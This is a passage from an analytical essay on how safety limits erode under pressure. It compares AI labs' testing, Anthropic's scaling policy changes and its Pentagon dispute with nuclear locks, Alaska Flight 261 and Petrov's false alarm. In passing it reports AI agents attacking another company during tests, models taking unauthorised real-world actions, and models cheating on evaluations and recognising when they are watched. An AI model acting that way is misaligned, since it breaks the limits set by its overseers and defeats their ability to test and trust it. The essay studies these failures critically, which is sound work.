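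Operational pressure does not obviously explain this departure. The policy was already in writing, and nobody seems to have decided that it was too slow or too expensive. A complicated training system can produce a violation without anyone choosing it if the software does not check for violations. An automatic check before each run would be more likely to catch such a mistake than rest, longer deadlines or a stronger safety culture would be to prevent it.

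Not every lapse in a laboratory is evidence that its safety limits are eroding. An investigator who found only that OpenAI had broken its policy several times might assume that researchers had gradually stopped taking the policy seriously.

### Days to test a model instead of weeks

Some outside evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that laboratories were also giving them far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to probe the model for biological risks.

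AI can now do part of the testing, so less time does not always mean less testing. But the models have also become harder to test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that they cheat more and increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators therefore need more time to work out whether a good result is genuine.

Evaluators have little power to insist on more testing time, because laboratories give them access voluntarily. Chan said that "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who asks for another month risks losing access to the next model. The limit depends on the discretion of the laboratory, which is also the party that a delay would hurt.

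Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late, because a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

### The appeal for a joint slowdown

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". By September more than 1,300 people had signed.

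If competition pushes laboratories to release models early, one employee's caution has little chance of delaying a release. An employee who asks for another month of testing is asking the company to let its competitors get a month ahead. The company might readily agree if every laboratory had to do the same extra testing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not oppose the appeal. He said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped to shape the text. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two outside organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with much of the work behind the appeal. Until a binding agreement exists, a company gives up little by supporting such an appeal.

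Anthropic takes a similar position on acting alone. After reading the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but thinks the whole industry must carry out the rest of the proposal. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its research.

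OpenAI's training pause is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. The company chose to stop some of its most important work, at what it called significant cost. But it did so after its agents had attacked another company, and a pause like that is much harder to justify when the only evidence is a tester's unease.

### Staff who said their companies were moving too fast

In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. According to Nolan, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, partly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks,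 who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees were more concerned and that companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Such fears already existed in 2022, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers and the typical respondent saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan reports that concern appears to be growing, and that many researchers in the laboratories were alarmed when models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world.

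Anthropic, like OpenAI, took steps to pause training while it investigated those incidents, though both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models. Their executives deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for all the companies.

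The employees' statements are good evidence that they feel pressure and fear the consequences, but weaker evidence that any particular limit has eroded. The people who sign appeals, resign or speak out publicly may be more worried than their colleagues, and most of them describe the race in general rather than a test that someone cut short. Such open objection could even mean that staff judgement still has some influence.

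### How little outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, usually after something has gone wrong. OpenAI described its testers' unease about GPT-4o only because the update failed. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions and that the company promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report about five weeks after disclosing its role in the incident.

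Evaluators see more, but the companies set the terms. The agreement for METR's spring review of Anthropic let the company veto publication, although Anthropic neither did so nor removed anything. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but because of the redactions, readers cannot check whether Anthropic's staff interpreted the evidence reasonably.

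OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at its offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They mostly examined how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. The team's observation in May and the advice of 27 June fell outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the tests.

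An informal limit that works leaves even less trace. Whether a researcher persuades a manager to test a model for another week or stops asking for such delays, the public sees only the release date. No laboratory has published a record of how often its staff asked for a delay, how often they got one, and what happened when they did not.

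## Whether written rules and technical locks last longer

Even when a safety limit is written down or built into equipment so that it doesn't depend on one person, somebody can still change the rule or open the lock. That person may be under the same pressure as a drone pilot or an on-call engineer.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required American forces to keep custody of them, which in practice meant that guards watched the weapons and pilots waited for orders. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, inspected the bases. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* reports that they saw fully operational American weapons on aircraft whose foreign pilots could take off with or without authorisation.

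The committee considered these custody arrangements inadequate and possibly illegal, and recommended electronic locks. Military officers thought locks were redundant because they trusted the existing controls. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued that no single device could make a weapon both safer and readier to use.

According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, President Kennedy wondered whether control of the nuclear weapons "actually conformed to law". He sent no more of them to allies until there were plans to lock them. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

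These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. A pilot who took off without orders could no longer use the bomb unless a higher headquarters supplied the code.

A lock does little if the people it restrains know the code. Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, claimed that until 1977 the unlocking panel in their launch centres had to read 00000000 and that every crew knew this. The missiles stood in silos in the United States, so Kennedy's order for NATO did not cover them. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress it had never used such a code.

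Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Crews using the 1973 edition were to keep the switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else until the 1978 edition added one. He also quoted Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres. These documents strongly support his main point that crews could unlock the missiles without a code from outside. The denial might still be narrowly accurate if the Air Force did not regard the zeros as a code.

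Strategic Air Command installed the stronger lock partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers nap during a shift. According to Blair, crews had long been sleeping on duty, which broke the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons. Once naps were allowed, the command needed something else to stop the officer who was awake from acting alone. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

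### Approved maintenance delays before Flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A jackscrew turning inside a nut tilts the small wing on the plane's tail, which pilots use to keep the nose level. The NTSB, which investigates American air crashes, found that the nut's threads had failed because the airline had not greased them enough. About 90% of the threads' thickness had worn away, according to BTW Media.

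The airline had a written schedule for this work, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to accept any change to it. According to Situation Room, a website that summarises accident reports, mechanics greased the jackscrew every 700 flight hours in 1985, but the airline lengthened the interval in steps to eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours, by 1996. The site also reports that the interval between checks for wear grew to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours.

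Longer intervals between greasings made each missed one more dangerous. In 1985, one missed greasing left the jackscrew without fresh grease for 1,400 hours. By 1996, that figure had risen to about 5,100 hours. The September 1999 greasing, the last before the crash, was missed or inadequate.

The schedule also limited the chances to catch the wear. Aviation Maintenance Magazine reports that a new jackscrew has less than 0.010 inches of play and that the airline had to replace it above 0.040 inches. Two years before the crash, a lead mechanic found that this aircraft's jackscrew had reached the limit. Colleagues measured it again, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service. The next check was not due for 30 months, and the aircraft crashed before then. Inspections after the accident found no comparable damage on other airlines' MD-80s, but two more Alaska Airlines aircraft had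 severely worn jackscrew nuts.

Regulators can have good reasons to approve longer intervals, such as experience showing that a part wears slowly. But The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the board found the FAA had repeatedly allowed these extensions without good reason, and that its supervision of the airline had been deficient for at least several years.

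Someone with authority therefore approved and recorded every extension, but nobody examined the risk properly. The small steps fit Dekker's account of drift. The airline could follow its schedule exactly even as the schedule allowed longer gaps between greasings. Investigators could reconstruct the steps from the paperwork after the crash, but nobody had used it beforehand to ask whether greasing the part less than a third as often was still safe.

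### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, in September 2023. Its central promise, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The promise applied to the whole company, so no individual researcher had to argue for a pause.

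The policy changed in small steps before the promise disappeared. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company raised the amount of improvement a model could accumulate between full assessments from three months' worth to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance. In May 2025, the same month it began applying a security standard to its models, it narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

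This looks like the jackscrew schedule, but Anthropic published its reasons. It said, for example, that assessing models every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Through all these revisions, it kept its central promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

The February 2026 version ended that promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are managing the risk well, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but does not promise one. It also publishes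 regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND judged the highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". The company also wrote in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, it mentioned "heightened competition" as well.

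The argument about competitors has some merit, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and competition was always likely to create them. Anthropic also states in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before having to keep it in those circumstances. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which a government announces a policy that it will later have good reason to abandon.

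Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The company could reply that it always described the policy as one it would revise, and that a promise it could not keep would have misled people. It also says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

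No one outside the company's own governance had to agree to the change. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic. The company also decides whether it has the evidence about competitors that would require a delay. Later in 2026 it took steps to pause training while it investigated incidents with its models, but by then it was choosing to do so rather than keeping its old promise.

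### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also tried to limit military use of its models with terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this limit purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

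In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the model could not carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law was written without AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised them.

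Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

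OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes" but says its agreement still protects similar limits. OpenAI (2026) says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* explains that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, behind safety checks the company operates itself, so it can verify that nobody crosses these lines.

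If those checks work, OpenAI has some of the technical control that Anthropic lacked. But The Intercept (2026) points out that the public has no proof that they work, and Amodei told his staff the arrangement was "safety theater". OpenAI would also have to be willing to block a customer that had just punished another supplier for saying no.

It is therefore unclear whether the change of supplier weakened the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. But Anthropic could not preserve them by refusing, because the Pentagon could use another supplier. The more suppliers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will agree. Suppose five companies could do the work and each has an 80% chance of refusing on safety grounds. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 33%, so the customer has about a 67% chance of finding a willing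 supplier.

The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon imposed under two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and violated one of those laws. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

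Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. As of early December, no decision appears to be public.

A victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits, because even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that suppliers of critical technology create uncertainty when they keep control over lawful military uses. A law passed by Congress would avoid this objection because elected officials would set the limit, and the Pentagon could not escape it by changing suppliers. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies might have prevented the current race if they had pushed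 to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Individual restraint sometimes holds without any rule or lock. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Petrov's instructions were to pass the warning up the chain of command, where leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, but he reported a false alarm.

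Petrov thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain. He was right to doubt the warning, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so nobody knows whether a different report would have led to war. But he used his discretion to catch a mistake that a stricter rule, such as automatically forwarding every alarm, would have passed on.

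In some ways, Petrov's decision may have been easier to get right than a routine one. The stakes were obvious, and he had not learned from a series of false launches to accept the computer's answer. The Minuteman crews who slept on duty also worked in nuclear command posts, but each nap made the shift easier and did no visible harm. The paid testers who supervised Anthropic's coding agent likewise refused fewer dangerous commands after dozens of ordinary ones.

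However, Petrov is famous because his judgement proved correct, so his case is little evidence of how often people resist. The Thiokol managers also faced a single dramatic decision, and they gave way within half an hour. One difference is that an important customer wanted Thiokol to approve the launch, while nobody stood to gain if Petrov confirmed an attack.

A limit that is tested routinely can be more likely to fail than one tested in a single crisis, even if people are better at keeping it each time. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of resisting pressure in one crisis and a 99.9% chance of keeping a limit each time in routine work. Over 1,000 independent routine decisions, the chance of never giving way is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. Locks are therefore most useful where the same decision comes up constantly, which is also where Kaplow's argument for precise rules is strongest. Rare and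 unfamiliar alarms are harder to plan for.

### Who must agree and what others can see

The cases differ in who could relax the limit and in how much other people could find out.

| Limit | Who had to agree to relax it | What others could see |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock on a NATO weapon | A higher headquarters that held the code | The crew's request for the code |
| Minuteman lock before 1977, by Blair's account | Nobody outside the launch centre | Very little, since the switches already showed the code |
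| Jackscrew maintenance intervals | The airline and the FAA | Each approved extension, in the airline's and FAA's records |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic's leaders and board | The new policy and a list of changes |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Anthropic, unless the Pentagon changed suppliers | A public dispute |
| Petrov's restraint | Petrov | Only what he reported |

Five cases cannot show how often each kind of limit fails, especially since most became known because something went wrong. They suggest that requiring a second person's agreement helps only if that person has different information or is under different pressure. A headquarters that holds a nuclear code is in a different situation from the pilot in the cockpit. The FAA was separate from Alaska Airlines, but it approved the extensions without good reason. Anthropic's board has to consider the same competitors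 as the managers who propose a change.

Written limits also make changes easier to spot, even when the limits do not last. When Anthropic dropped its promise, critics could compare the old and new texts and object within days. Nobody could make that comparison when an Israeli intelligence officer began spending 20 seconds on a name. Carey's proposed map of autonomy zones would create a similar record of commanders' decisions. But as the jackscrew schedule shows, someone has to compare the current limit with the original, not only with the previous version.

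Changing a technical lock can leave less evidence than changing a written rule if the people who control the lock can change it quietly. If a drone maker removes an approval step in an update, a pilot may learn of it only from a new option on the screen. OpenAI plans to have software end a test when nobody answers a severe alert. This would take the decision away from tired on-call staff, much as the 1977 codes stopped missile crews from unlocking missiles on their own. But the crews got their codes from outside the launch centre, while OpenAI would control both the tests and the software that stops them.
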